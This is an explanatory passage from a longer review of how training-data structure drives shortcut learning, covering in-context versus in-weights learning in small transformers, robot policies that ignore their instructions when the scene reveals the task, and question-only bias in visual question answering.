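*Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Chan, Santoro and colleagues, 2022) studied this choice with Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters with 20 drawings of each. Every training sequence had eight image-label pairs followed by a query. In most experiments, 90% of the sequences were "bursty", meaning the query's character appeared three times among the eight pairs. A second character also appeared three times, so the model could not succeed by copying the most common label. The other 10% contained random characters, so the query rarely had a match and the model usually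 had to rely on a label stored in its weights.

The model was a 12-layer transformer with about 830,000 weights, and each character class kept the same label throughout training. The in-context test used two characters that had never appeared in training, with four examples of each. Their labels, 0 and 1, were assigned at random in every sequence, so chance accuracy was 50%. In the in-weights test, all nine images came from different classes and had their training labels. The context therefore didn't help, and a random guess would be right about once in 1,600 tries.

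### What pushed the network toward the context

As training included a larger share of bursty sequences, in which items repeat, the model got better at reading labels from the context and worse at recalling them.

Increasing the number of classes from 100 to 1,600 also strengthened in-context learning and weakened in-weights learning, and the trend continued when the researchers rotated and mirrored the drawings to make 12,800 classes. With more classes, the model sees each one less often, but this doesn't fully explain the effect. The model with 1,600 classes memorised labels more slowly even after the same number of exposures to each class. The result for 12,800 classes is harder to interpret because some characters look the same after a rotation or reflection, so the same drawing could have two labels.

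In-context learning was weaker when each class was a single unchanging image, and it tended to grow when the researchers added random noise to the image or used all 20 drawings. This surprised them. The variation made recognition harder, which hurt memorising more than in-context learning, although one would expect it to hurt both.

### Several labels for one character

A stored label is still right every time when the training data has more repetition, more classes or more variation. These changes slow memorising or give the model more to read, but they don't force it to use the context. Similarly, varying the filler lengths in the copying task weakened the positional shortcut without making it wrong.

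Chan and colleagues also gave each class several labels, picking one at random for each sequence and keeping it the same throughout that sequence. Because this is crossed pairing, it is the most direct test of whether a recurring cue makes a network use the context.

If a class has *m* equally common labels, a model that relies on recall alone can be right only 1/*m* of the time, and log₂ *m* bits of uncertainty remain. Two labels give 50% accuracy and one bit of uncertainty, while eight give 12.5% and three bits. In a bursty sequence, the context removes all of this uncertainty because it contains the label. When 90% of sequences are bursty, the context removes an average of about 0.9 bits with two labels and 2.7 bits with eight. Chan and colleagues found that in-context learning did increase with the number of labels per class.

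### Keeping both abilities

When all classes were equally common, no model in these experiments had both abilities. Large language models clearly do, since they know many facts and can also pick up a new word from a few examples. Chan and colleagues suspected that the skewed frequencies of words were responsible. In a Zipf distribution, the class in position *x* of the frequency ranking has a probability proportional to

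1/*x*^α

With α = 0, all classes are equally common. Larger values concentrate the data on a few classes, and English has an α of about 1.

With 12,800 classes and α = 1, the ten most common classes make up about 29% of the data, while the rarest appears about once in 128,000 draws. A model trained on this mixture recalled the labels of the ten most common classes and could also read new labels from the context. With α = 0, a model could only read labels from the context, and with larger values of α, in-context learning declined. None of the models memorised the rare classes, which presumably kept the context useful.

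The in-context test compared the model's outputs only for the two labels in the sequence, which made the balance at α = 1 look more even than it was. The model did worse when the test included every label, because it often gave one that was not in the sequence.

Architecture also mattered. Plain recurrent networks and LSTMs never beat chance on the in-context test, although Chan and colleagues tried 15 training settings for each design at each of two depths. The transformers recalled stored labels at least as well as the recurrent networks did, so better memorisation by the recurrent networks doesn't explain the difference. But the labels were fixed in these runs, so a network could get nearly every training sequence right without using the context. LSTMs can hold a symbol for 1,000 steps when a task requires it, and this experiment doesn't show how they would do if the labels changed in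 every sequence.

### Why in-context learning can fade

Chan and colleagues stopped training after 500,000 steps. Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, trained for up to 50 million. They made every sequence bursty, so a model could solve the whole task by reading the context. In-context learning rose and then declined while the training loss kept falling, so a developer watching only the loss would have missed the decline.

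More classes raised the peak of in-context learning and slowed its decline. More drawings per class also raised the peak at first, but the decline was steeper. With 256,000 images in total, 12,800 classes of 20 images preserved in-context learning much better than 1,600 classes of 160. A Zipf distribution with α = 1 delayed the peak, and with α = 2 in-context learning never appeared. Making the model deeper had no consistent effect.

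A moderate penalty on large weights stopped the decline in in-context learning for as long as Singh and colleagues trained the model, but it left the model with little or no ability to recall labels. Penalising only the attention layers did not help, but penalising the image encoder or the layers between the attention layers did. Earlier work had found stored associations in those in-between layers. These results suggest that in-context learning fades because memorised labels displace it.

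Singh and colleagues suspected that memory wins, even when both methods can solve the task, because attention never matches the query to the context perfectly. *Toward Understanding In-Context vs. In-Weight Learning* (Chan, Chen and colleagues, 2024) develops a similar idea into a theory. Its simplified model contains two predictors and learns to use whichever has the lower error on each input.

The context predictor averages the labels on display, giving more weight to images that resemble the query. If there is a limit to how sharply it can tell images apart, some weight always goes to the wrong labels. Suppose an exact match can get at most e² ≈ 7.4 times the weight of a mismatch, and three of the eight pairs match. The probability of the right label is then at most

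3e² / (3e² + 5) ≈ 0.82

The stored predictor has no such ceiling. One version counts how often each label has followed an image. With *C* possible labels, after *N* sightings that all had the same label, it gives that label a probability of

(*N* + ½) / (*N* + *C*/2)

With ten possible labels, the probability is 0.70 after ten sightings and 0.82 after 20, so from then on memory is the better choice. With 1,600 possible labels, it takes about 3,500 sightings for memory to do equally well. These figures only illustrate the argument, since a transformer doesn't literally count labels, but they show why having many rare classes delays the switch.

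Chan, Chen and colleagues trained small transformers on artificial data and found that in-context learning faded when the images had moderate noise but persisted with twice as much noise, which made labels harder to memorise. They do not explain why it fades when in-context learning and memorisation could both in principle be perfect, as in the 2023 experiments.

### Using the context as a shortlist

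After its in-context learning faded, the model still made some use of the context. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) reproduced the decline in a two-layer transformer that saw only two item-label pairs before the query. They also tested a third possibility, that the model might recall the query's label from training but give it only if that label appears in the context.

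Suppose character P had the label 24 and Q had 25 in training, and the query is now P. The table shows the answer each strategy would produce.

| Pairs on display | Reading the pairs | Stored label alone | Stored label from the shortlist |
|---|---|---|---|
| P with 0, Q with 1 | 0 | 24 | no basis for an answer |
| R with 30, S with 31 | no basis for an answer | 24 | no basis for an answer |
| R with 24, S with 31 | no basis for an answer | 24 | 24 |
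| P with 25, Q with 24 | 25 | 24 | 24 |

At the end of training, the model scored barely above chance when the right label was missing from the context, but 98.7% when that label appeared there next to the wrong image. When the labels were swapped (last row), the model at first gave the label paired with the image in the context, and later gave the label it had memorized every time. Someone who ran only the first two tests in the table would have concluded that the model neither uses labels from the context nor recalls them from training.

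The two strategies share much of the same mechanism. In both, the second layer copies a label from the context. Initially, the first layer attaches each image to the label after it, so the second layer can search for an image that matches the query. Later, the first layer attends mostly to the label itself, and the second layer searches for the label that the network has memorized for the query.

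The shortlist also complicates the experiment with several labels per class. If each class has its own two labels, a model could store both and output whichever one appears in the sequence, without checking which image it goes with. Crossed pairing makes plain recall fail, but it doesn't rule out this hybrid. Reassigning the same few labels to different characters in every sequence rules out both plain recall and the hybrid.

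Reassigning the labels in every sequence forced the model to read the pairs, but it also made learning harder, at least in the small network. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues found that their two-layer model got stuck on a long plateau under this training. It learned quickly once they gave it the second layer of another model, which had trained with fixed labels and ended up using the shortlist. Training that led to the shortcut seems to have also produced a part that the intended rule needed.

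They also found a way to keep in-context learning without requiring it. It persisted when the query was an exact copy of one of the images on display, rather than another drawing of the same character. It also showed no sign of fading in a 12-layer model. Exact copies are easier to match, so this fits the idea that imperfect matching eventually gives memory the advantage.

Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026), in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, repeated both conditions with larger networks. With fixed labels, in-context learning again rose early and gradually declined as recall improved. With labels reassigned in every sequence, all four designs got past the plateau and reached almost 100% accuracy within a million steps, although an ordinary 12-layer model took longer to start improving than a 4-layer one.

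### How much the exceptions are worth

Gradient starvation, in which a learned shortcut leaves too little error to train anything else, has an exact form in this setting. Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, analysed simplified transformers that predict the second word of a pair. "Alan" might usually precede "Turing", for example, but precede "Baker" throughout some documents. Let *r* be the share of examples with rare words that the model can't memorise, and *v* the share of the remaining examples in which a common word has an unusual partner. Once the model has memorised the usual pairs, the gradient that trains it to use the context shrinks to a fraction

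*r* + (1 − *r*)*v*

of its original size. If 10% of examples have rare words and partners never change, a tenth of the gradient remains. If a fifth of the common words also have an unusual partner, the fraction rises to 0.28. With no rare words and no changed partners, almost nothing remains. Repeating the relevant pair *b* times multiplies the gradient by about *b*, provided the context contains many other pairs. The theory thus accounts for three of the effects that Chan and colleagues found in 2022: repetition, rare classes and changing labels.

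The simplified transformer memorises first, which delays in-context learning, whereas in the character experiments in-context learning came first. This is probably because the simplified transformer can learn all the usual pairs by adjusting a single quantity, while the character models had to memorise thousands of separate classes. In both settings, complete memorisation prevents in-context learning. When Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues switched a model to bursty data after it had fully learned the shortlist strategy, in-context learning never emerged.

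### How many tasks are enough?

Even if a model has to use the context, it may do so only to work out which familiar task it faces. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, tested how many tasks a transformer must see before it can learn new ones. Each task was a hidden list of eight numbers, **w**. The model saw up to 16 examples of inputs **x** with answers

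*y* = **w** · **x** + noise

and had to predict each answer from the examples before it. The same input has different answers in different tasks, so the input alone is not enough.

Two ideal strategies are possible. A memoriser keeps a list of the training tasks and averages them, giving most weight to those that best fit the examples. Ridge regression, a standard statistical method, calculates **w** from the examples and works for any task. Suppose each task is a single slope, the memoriser's list contains only the slopes 1 and 3, and the examples are the points (1, 5) and (2, 10). The memoriser gives a slope of 3, the closest on its list. Ridge regression, with the noise level used in the experiments, gives 25/5.25, or about 4.8, which is close to the true slope of 5.

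With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer behaved like the memoriser and did poorly on new tasks. With more tasks, it moved toward ridge regression. The effect of adding training data per task reversed between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. Below that range, more data brought the model closer to the memoriser, and above it, more data brought the model closer to ridge regression.

Above the threshold, the model generalised, even though the memoriser would have had a slightly lower loss on the training tasks. Training loss alone therefore can't explain why the model generalised. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) explains which strategy a model learns as a trade-off between the strategy's loss and its complexity. This explanation is close to the description-length argument for shortcuts.

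The threshold depends on the model and the tasks, so designers can't carry it over to other problems. Raventós and colleagues found that it was about 2,900 tasks for a smaller transformer, and that it rose with the number of layers, the width of the model and the number of values in each task. A stronger penalty on large weights lowered it. Larger models therefore needed more variety before they stopped memorising, so scale alone may not solve the problem.

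### Videos and language models

Most of this evidence comes from small networks and artificial sequences. *Eliciting In-Context Learning in Vision-Language Models for Videos* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested repetition, skewed frequencies and varied wording in models that describe people's actions in videos. Each training example contained 16 clips with descriptions, followed by a new clip. Half of the 16 shared the new clip's verb and half its noun, but none shared both, so the model could not just copy a description. The trained models improved steadily when given more examples, including on rare actions left out of training. All three properties of the training data contributed, though to different degrees. The test of varied wording is only loosely comparable to giving one character several labels, since it replaced synonyms and ambiguous words with standard terms.

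Repetition can also teach a model to copy indiscriminately. *Contrast Matters* (2026), a study of fine-tuning on language tasks, reports that the examples within a context must also contrast with one another for the model to learn from them rather than copy whatever labels it sees. The 2022 sequences had some of that contrast because a second character appeared as often as the right one.

Pretrained language models can read arbitrary labels from a prompt. In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, Gao (2026) traced how three models with 3 to 4 billion weights classify sentences this way. At each label's position, attention heads record what kind of sentence came before it, and later heads use that record to find the label for a new sentence. Another signal indicates whether any label has appeared more than once. Without that signal, the later heads attend to the beginning of the prompt, and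 the model favors no label.

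## What do robot policies learn when each scene has only one task?

The models in the character experiments could ignore the labelled pictures as long as each character kept its number. A robot's instruction can be redundant in the same way. If every demonstration with a cabinet in view shows the robot opening it, the robot can reproduce them all without using the instruction "open the cabinet". Here the scene is the cue, because it recurs, and the instruction is the context.

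Most of the robots in this research run vision-language-action models. Developers further train a model that has already learned from images and text, using demonstrations of robot tasks. In each demonstration, an operator performs a task with the robot while a computer records the camera images and the movements. Each demonstration comes with a short instruction, such as "put the corn in the pot". The finished model, called a policy, receives the current images and an instruction and outputs a short sequence of movements. It repeats this with new images until the task is done.

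Collecting demonstrations is slow, so operators usually set up a scene and repeat one task in it many times. As *LangForce* points out, this makes the instruction easy to guess from the picture. *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify* describes a further imbalance within each demonstration, which contains many images but only one instruction. Despite this imbalance, a policy would still need the instruction if demonstrations in the same scene had different tasks, though mostly at the start and wherever the task branches again. At other points the images reveal the task. For example, once the gripper is closing on the corn, the picture shows which object the instruction named.

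### Policies that never received an instruction

*LangForce* measured how much a policy could do without instructions by training one on images alone. It used LIBERO, a benchmark with four suites of simulated tasks for a robot arm. In LIBERO-Spatial, ten tasks share one goal and differ only in where the objects start. In LIBERO-Object, each target comes with its own arrangement of other objects. LIBERO-Long has longer tasks, again with one task per scene. In LIBERO-Goal, a single scene supports ten tasks, such as putting a bowl in the drawer or on the stove, so only the instruction identifies the right one.

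Without instructions, the policy succeeded in 90.2% of trials on Spatial, 99.6% on Object and 86.0% on Long. On Goal it succeeded in 9.8%, about what a policy would score by performing the same one of the ten tasks every time. A policy trained with instructions scored 97.4% on Goal. On 24 simulated tabletop tasks from RoboCasa, the policy scored 44.6% without instructions and 47.8% with them.

This partial-input baseline shows that most of these tasks didn't require the instruction, but not that policies given the instruction ignore it. In *When Vision Overrides Language*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing that by running three trained policies without instructions: OpenVLA-OFT (a version of the open model OpenVLA), π0, and π0's successor, π0.5. In the table, the first two columns of results come from *LangForce* and the other three from Fang and colleagues.

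| Suite | Trained with instructions | Trained without | OpenVLA-OFT, instruction removed | π0.5, instruction removed | π0, instruction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 97.8% | 90.2% | 83.2% | 68.2% | 28.0% |
| Object | 98.8% | 99.6% | 98.2% | 56.6% | 26.8% |
| Long | 92.0% | 86.0% | 85.0% | 71.6% | 15.6% |
| Goal | 97.4% | 9.8% | 10.0% | 10.2% | 3.4% |

With their instructions, all three finished policies had average success rates over 94%. When the instruction was empty, OpenVLA-OFT's success rate barely fell on the Object suite, so it can't have depended on the instruction there. π0 lost most of its success in every suite, even where the scene alone would have been enough to identify the task. It may have relied on the instruction, or it may have failed because an empty instruction was unlike anything in its training.

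*LangForce* also reports an experiment on two large collections of real-world demonstrations. A policy trained without instructions reached a training loss of 0.13, compared with 0.08 when instructions were included. It almost never succeeded in a simulator whose scenes looked different from the demonstrations. *LangForce* presents this as key evidence that policies take a visual shortcut. But a policy trained with instructions succeeded in 55.2% of trials in the same simulator, so it is very unlikely to have ignored them.

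### Swapping the instruction

Replacing the instruction with a different valid one is more informative than removing it. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, ran this conflict test on LIBERO. They started the robot in one task's scene, gave it the instruction for another task possible in that scene, and recorded which task it completed first. Both instructions came from the benchmark, so unfamiliar wording can't explain the failures.

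In LIBERO-Goal, OpenVLA-OFT completed the instructed task in 97% of episodes. In LIBERO-Object, although the object named in the instruction was in view, the policy completed the instructed task in only 0 to 1% of episodes and the scene's usual task in 97 to 100%. Gibberish instructions did not change its success at the usual task in LIBERO-Object, but in LIBERO-Goal they made it do a default task, either turning on the stove or putting the bowl on it.

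Those figures come from separate policies, each trained on one suite. A single policy trained on all four suites followed the swapped instruction in 98% of episodes in Goal and 0% in Object. The policy had learned to act on instructions in Goal, but this didn't carry over to scenes where the instruction had never made a difference during training. A few scenes with crossed pairings may therefore do little for the rest of a dataset.

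Xie and Alanwar found that π0.5 matched OpenVLA-OFT in LIBERO-Goal but differed in LIBERO-Object, where it completed the instructed task in 28% of episodes, the scene's usual task in 30%, and neither in 42%. The instruction, though redundant in training, often disrupted the usual task without redirecting the robot to the instructed one. When the instruction matches the scene, π0.5 succeeds on 98.2% of Object trials, so an ordinary test would not reveal the problem.

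A policy can also follow the image instead of the instruction when the instruction is very simple. *LA4VLA* (Lin, Du and colleagues, 2026) trained a policy on short movements with instructions such as "lower the object downward toward the target". With the matching image, 98% of the policy's movements went in the instructed direction. With an image from a demonstration of the opposite movement, only 35% did, which is below the 50% expected by chance. Without an image, the figure was 63%.

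Fang and colleagues made the test harder by writing new instructions for familiar LIBERO scenes, some involving objects that had previously been in the background. π0.5 completed the new task in 13.2% of trials and the old training task in 60.9%. To check whether policies failed because they had never learned the necessary movements, the researchers removed the old task's target from some scenes and gave the same new instructions. Average success across the three policies doubled, from 20% to 40%. The old target therefore caused many of the failures, but the policies still failed most of the time without it.

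### A coloured square that the policy never learned

Xie and Alanwar acknowledge that the contrast between LIBERO's suites is only a correlation, because the suites differ in ways besides how useful their instructions are. They tried to establish the cause by changing the training data.

They fine-tuned OpenVLA twice on the 428 demonstrations of LIBERO-Goal. For one run, they painted a coloured square in the corner of every image from the main camera, using a different colour for each of the ten tasks. The square identified the task in every training frame, as the layout does in LIBERO-Object. If a policy drops any input it doesn't need, the one trained on these images should have stopped following instructions.

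The policy followed instructions almost exactly as before. When the square indicated one task and the instruction another, the policy completed the instructed task in 92% of episodes, compared with 93% for the policy trained without squares. When the instruction was unreadable, it completed the task that the square indicated in only 7 to 8% of episodes. The policy trained without squares completed the same tasks in 3 to 6% of episodes with no square to guide it. Removing the square or changing its colour altered none of the results by more than 5 percentage points.

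This result is strong evidence against the simplest explanation of the suites, that a policy uses the instruction only to the extent that it adds information. In both the painted images and LIBERO-Object, the instruction adds zero bits once the image is known, yet one policy followed the instruction and the other didn't. The result is also a counterexample to the argument in *LangForce* that a policy cannot learn to depend on an instruction that the scene already determines.

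When two cues are each sufficient, conditional mutual information can't predict which one the model will use, because neither adds anything once the other is known. Xie and Alanwar think it depends on which cue the model is better prepared to use when training begins. The base model had already learned to process instructions, so the instruction reduced the error first and left little from which to learn about the square. This is gradient starvation again, except that the model learned to use the intended input. They suggest that the model used the layout in LIBERO-Object because the part that processes images already represented it.

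Their explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it directly because no run made the square the only guide to the task. The policy may have failed to use the square because other cues also identified the task, or because the square was too hard to learn. The square covered 1/64 of the image, and random cropping sometimes trimmed it during training. The researchers also used low-rank fine-tuning, which trains a small set of added weights, and stopped after 15,005 steps. Longer training, a larger square or full fine-tuning might have given a different result.

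The experiment shows that a policy can leave a shortcut unused even when it is perfectly reliable and present in every training image. Finding such a shortcut in a dataset is therefore a reason to run a conflict test, not proof that the policy has learned it. But designers can't count on the instruction's head start, since it didn't help in LIBERO-Object.

### When the camera angle gives the task away

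Large robot datasets can create shortcuts even when no single laboratory has made an obvious mistake. Open X-Embodiment, a widely used collection of over a million demonstrations, combines many smaller datasets, each with its own cameras, rooms and tasks. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) tested three policies trained on this collection in simulation. They told the policies to put a spoon on a towel, a task from one of the smaller datasets, but all three kept doing a task from another dataset, picking up a Coke can.

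The researchers blame two properties of the collection: there is little variety within each smaller dataset, and the datasets are very different from one another. Suppose two laboratories contribute equally and share neither camera viewpoints nor tasks. The viewpoint then reveals the laboratory, which provides one bit of information about the task. Xing and colleagues divide this bit by the average of the total entropies of the viewpoints and the tasks, which gives

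strength of the link = 4 / (4 + *D*)

Here *D* is the sum of four entropies, one for the viewpoints and one for the tasks in each laboratory's data. If each laboratory has one viewpoint and one task, *D* is 0 and the strength is 1. If each has four equally common viewpoints and four equally common tasks, every entropy is 2 bits, so *D* is 8 and the strength falls to a third.

More variety within each laboratory's data makes the original bit a smaller share of the total but doesn't remove it, because a viewpoint from one laboratory still never appears with a task from the other. Varied filler lengths in the copying task similarly weakened a shortcut without making it wrong. To reduce the bit itself, the datasets have to overlap.

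Xing and colleagues tested both properties with training sets made from LIBERO-Spatial. Each set had two halves, and each half combined its own range of viewpoints with its own object positions and instructions. They then tested the policies on object positions from one half, seen from the viewpoints of the other. Policies trained on the least varied and most separated sets relied completely on the viewpoint and never succeeded. Widening the two ranges of viewpoints or moving them closer together reduced this reliance, as did using more object positions or interleaving the positions of the two halves. The policies generally stopped performing the wrong task before they began to succeed at the right one.

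The experiment covered three policies, including π0, which had already been trained on large robot datasets. Increasing the number of object positions helped the two policies that received instructions. It didn't help the third, which had no separate signal indicating which differences between scenes mattered.

In another comparison, adding viewpoints to the training set reduced one policy's success on the swapped combinations to zero. The set originally had two viewpoints, each shared by several tasks, so the policy couldn't infer the task from the viewpoint. The researchers then increased the number to ten but gave each task its own viewpoint, which made the viewpoint enough to identify the task.

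### Recording the missing combinations

The most direct remedy is to record new combinations of scenes and tasks, though it may not be necessary to record all of them. Xing and colleagues fine-tuned π0 on a real robot arm with two tasks, each recorded from a different camera. When they swapped the cameras, the policy succeeded in 20% of trials and often performed the task that had been paired with that camera in training. They then added demonstrations with a third object, recorded from both cameras. Success on the swapped combinations rose to 75%, and the shortcut disappeared.

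The new demonstrations still showed each of the first two tasks only from its original camera. They probably helped because each viewpoint now came with two different instructions. If the three tasks are equally common and nothing else in the image reveals the task, the instruction now adds about 0.92 bits of information about the task beyond what the viewpoint provides, up from zero.

The researchers also made artificial images of each task from the other camera's position. This supplied every missing combination of camera and task without new recordings, but success rose only to 55%. Flaws in these images may explain the difference.

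A few extra demonstrations can also help within a single scene. Fang and colleagues fine-tuned π0.5 on 20 demonstrations of one main task in each scene and added zero, one or two demonstrations of each alternative task. Across four alternative tasks, the robot succeeded in 3 of 40 trials with no demonstrations of the alternatives, 8 with one of each and 22 with two. Each task had only ten trials, so the individual results were noisy, and success on one task fell slightly with the second demonstration.

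*LangForce* recommends that future data collection prioritize scenes with several possible tasks. Re-recording existing datasets would be expensive, so two other groups have tried to create the missing contrasts from old recordings.

### New instructions for old images

*CAST* (Glossop, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used a vision-language model to suggest other instructions that a robot could have followed at points in its recordings. For example, where the robot had turned right toward a hallway, it could have turned left toward a door. A simpler policy, trained on commands such as "turn left" and "go forward", generated the movements for the new instructions. The resulting data crossed images with instructions, pairing the same image with several instructions that each required a different movement.

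The researchers compared a policy trained on the expanded data with one trained only on descriptions of what the robot had actually done. On 27 real-world navigation instructions, the first policy's success rate was 27 percentage points higher. In tests with a robot arm, the two performed about equally in scenes without distracting objects, but the extra instructions doubled the success rate when distracting objects were present. This suggests that the policy got better at choosing what to do rather than at handling objects.

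The gains came from rather unreliable labels. Human judges found only about 70% of the new instructions and movements correct, and some of the movements would probably have caused a collision. Glossop and colleagues report that the trained policy still avoided collisions well.

Yang, Na and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scene, Different Task*, changed the instruction without requiring any new movements. Their simulated robot had to pick up one of four coloured cubes and place it on one of four coloured plates. The demonstrations included only the four pairings in which the colours matched. After ordinary fine-tuning, three policies each succeeded on at least 98.8% of trials with those pairings, but on only 8.4%, 2.8% and 1.1% of trials with the other 12.

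When a real robot was told to put the blue cube on the green plate, it picked up the blue cube but put it on the blue plate. In every demonstration where the gripper held a blue cube, the cube ended up on the blue plate, so the second half of the instruction had never been necessary.

The researchers kept the image from a demonstration and changed the instruction to an unseen pairing. The right movement then depends on which step the change affects:

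- If only a later step changes, such as the plate while the robot is still reaching for the cube, the recorded movement is still correct.
- If the current step changes, another demonstration shows how to perform the new step, but with the robot and objects in different positions.

To use that other demonstration, the policy builds two internal representations, one of the step to perform and one of what the cameras show. Training combines the step representation from the changed instruction with the camera representation from the other demonstration, and teaches the policy to produce the movement recorded in that demonstration. This trains the policy on the changed instruction without pairing a movement with a scene where it would be wrong.

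Success on the 12 unseen pairings rose to 84.2%, 64.3% and 72.1%. Both kinds of changed instruction were needed. Yang and colleagues tested each kind separately in two of the policies. Success was 0.4% and 5.3% when only later steps changed, and 14.7% and 12.1% when only the current step changed. The policies had to learn both when a change in the instruction should alter their movement and when it should not.

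On the real robot, successes on unseen pairings rose from 9 to 43 out of 60 trials. The method was weaker on longer tasks. When the simulated robot also had to press one of two buttons, the three policies completed 31.9% to 62.6% of trials with unseen combinations with the method, compared with about 1% at best with ordinary fine-tuning. The method also assumes that the steps always come in the same order and that the demonstrations show every step at least once.

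### Changing how the policy trains or acts

Some remedies leave the recordings alone and try to give the instruction more influence. Fang and colleagues do this after training. At each moment they compute one movement with the instruction and another from the images alone, then exaggerate the difference:

movement = image-only movement + ω × (full movement − image-only movement)

Suppose a policy would move the robot 10 cm to the right based on the images alone, but only 4 cm when it is also given the instruction. With ω = 1.5, the robot moves 10 + 1.5 × (4 − 10) = 1 cm. On the new instructions for LIBERO scenes, π0.5's success rate rose from 13.2% to 21.7% when a separately trained network supplied the image-only movement. OpenVLA-OFT, which had largely ignored these instructions, improved only from 0.4% to 2.1%. When the instruction hardly changes the movement, there is little difference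 to amplify, and too large an ω makes the robot imprecise.

When Yang and colleagues tried the technique on their cubes and plates, it raised success on unseen pairings to 66.5% for one policy but left the other two below 7%.

A common way to prepare a network for this kind of guidance is to omit the instruction from some training examples. Fang and colleagues found that this reduced π0.5's success on new instructions in LIBERO-Spatial scenes from 24.4% to 3.7%. The examples without instructions had given the model more practice at acting on the image alone.

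*LangForce* changes the training objective instead. It rewards the policy for movements that are more likely with the instruction than without it, using the ratio

log [*p*(movement | image, instruction) / *p*(movement | image)]

By Bayes' rule, this ratio also measures how much easier the instruction is to guess from the image once the movement is known. Its average over the training data is the conditional mutual information between instruction and movement. In principle, then, the new objective can make a policy more sensitive to whatever ambiguity the training set contains, but it provides no reward where each scene has exactly one task.

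In the simulator with different-looking scenes, the method raised success from 55.2% to 66.5%, with 2.3 points of that gain coming from a change in the network's design. On RoboCasa, where the instruction had seemed nearly unnecessary, success rose from 47.8% to 52.6%. A real robot that had to pick up the right vegetable succeeded in 97 of 120 trials, up from 71.

Lin and colleagues instead added training without images. They cut existing demonstrations into 33,000 short movements, gave each a description such as moving or lifting, and trained a policy on only the descriptions and movements, before or alongside ordinary training. Compared with ordinary training alone, their best versions improved average success by 45 points on real-robot tasks and by 3.43 points on LIBERO. The LIBERO gain is weak evidence of better instruction-following, since most of that benchmark can be done without instructions.

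Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) did the reverse in *APT* and trained on images first. The part of their model that generates movements learned which movements are plausible in a scene, without any instruction. They then added the instruction and trained the whole model to choose among those movements. They argue that the visual shortcut comes from skipping the first stage and training the movement generator on instructions and images together from the start.

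They compared their method with *LangForce* and π0.5 on two altered versions of LIBERO. One moves the objects but keeps the instruction, and the other changes which object the instruction names. The table gives averages over the four suites, calculated from their results.

| Method | Objects moved | Different object named | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 21% | 1% | 11% |
| *LangForce* | 7% | 21% | 14% |
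| *APT* | 27% | 28% | 27% |

*LangForce* did much better than π0.5 when the instruction changed but much worse when the objects moved. Xu and colleagues suspect that its objective makes a policy rely so heavily on the instruction that it neglects the layout. *LangForce* competes with their own method, so an independent comparison would be more convincing. Their policy did best overall but still failed nearly three-quarters of the time, on scenes adapted from a benchmark where π0.5 ordinarily succeeds in 97% of trials.

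## Does giving each question or fact several partners repair the shortcut?

A robot policy can ignore its instruction when the scene alone reveals the task. In visual question answering, where a model answers a written question about a picture, the model can often guess the answer from the question alone and ignore the picture. Here the question is the cue and the picture is the context. One repair is to pair each question with a second picture that has a different answer. Presenting each fact in several wordings looks like a similar repair and helps language models recall facts, but it works for a different reason, because the fact stays the same in every wording.

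### Answering from the question alone

The VQA dataset of 2015 contains 614,000 questions about 204,000 photographs, with ten people's answers to each question. In *Making the V in VQA Matter*, Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016) found that many of the answers were easy to guess from the question's opening words. "Tennis" was right for 41% of the questions beginning "What sport is", and "2" for 39% of those beginning "How many". A program that said "yes" to every question beginning "Do you see a" would have scored 87% on those questions. This was partly because people wrote the questions while looking at the photographs, so they tended to ask about a clock tower only when they could see one.

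Balancing yes and no answers over the whole dataset would not have solved this, because a model could still guess well from the first few words of a question. The answer to questions beginning "Is there a clock" was yes 98% of the time, and the answer to "Is the man standing" was no 69% of the time. A fix has to raise the uncertainty about the answer once the question is known, which was *H*(*R* | *Q*) in the letter task.

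Natural language inference had the same problem, since a model could often label a pair of sentences from only one of them. Brown and colleagues recount that Gururangan and colleagues changed the test, using a classifier that was given only the hypothesis to divide the examples into easy and hard ones. Goyal and colleagues changed the training data as well.

### A second picture with a different answer

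For each question, an image-recognition network found the 24 photographs most similar to the original. A worker saw these photographs with the question and its answer, and had to pick one where the question still made sense but the answer was different. Ten other people then answered the question for the new photograph. Zhang and colleagues had earlier done something similar for yes/no questions about clipart scenes, which workers could edit directly.

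This is crossed pairing. If the two photographs are equally common and have different answers, the photograph adds one bit of information about the answer. The photographs also resemble each other, so a rough impression of the scene helps little.

The finished dataset has about 1.1 million question-picture pairs, but the balance is incomplete. For 22% of the questions, workers found no suitable photograph among the 24; a banana that isn't yellow, for example, is hard to find. In about 9% of cases, the new photograph had the same answer as the old one. A rough calculation from these figures suggests that the best possible guesser could still get about 60% right without seeing the pictures.

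Goyal and colleagues tested four models. Three of them, including the winner of the 2016 VQA challenge, used the pictures, and the fourth was given only the question. They trained each model on the original data, on a balanced set of similar size, and on the full balanced set, which was almost twice as large.

| Model | Original training, original test | Original training, balanced test | Balanced training (similar size), balanced test | Full balanced training, balanced test |
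|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 48.2% | 41.4% | 41.5% | 43.0% |
| Simple picture model | 54.4% | 47.6% | 49.2% | 51.6% |
| Co-attention model | 57.1% | 50.3% | 51.9% | 54.6% |
| 2016 challenge winner | 60.4% | 54.2% | 56.1% | 59.1% |

Every model lost six or seven points on the balanced test. The researchers take this to confirm that the models had been exploiting the questions. But the question-only model lost just as much, so the challenge winner's lead over it only changed from 12.2 points to 12.8. The models had been using the pictures to some extent, and guessable questions had inflated all the scores.

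Retraining gives better evidence that balanced data changes what a model learns. When retrained on a balanced set of similar size, the models that used pictures gained 1.6 to 1.9 points, while the question-only model gained almost nothing. If the gains had come only from matching the test's answer frequencies, the question-only model should have gained too. The challenge winner improved on yes/no and number questions, but its accuracy on all other questions fell slightly unless it was trained on the full set.

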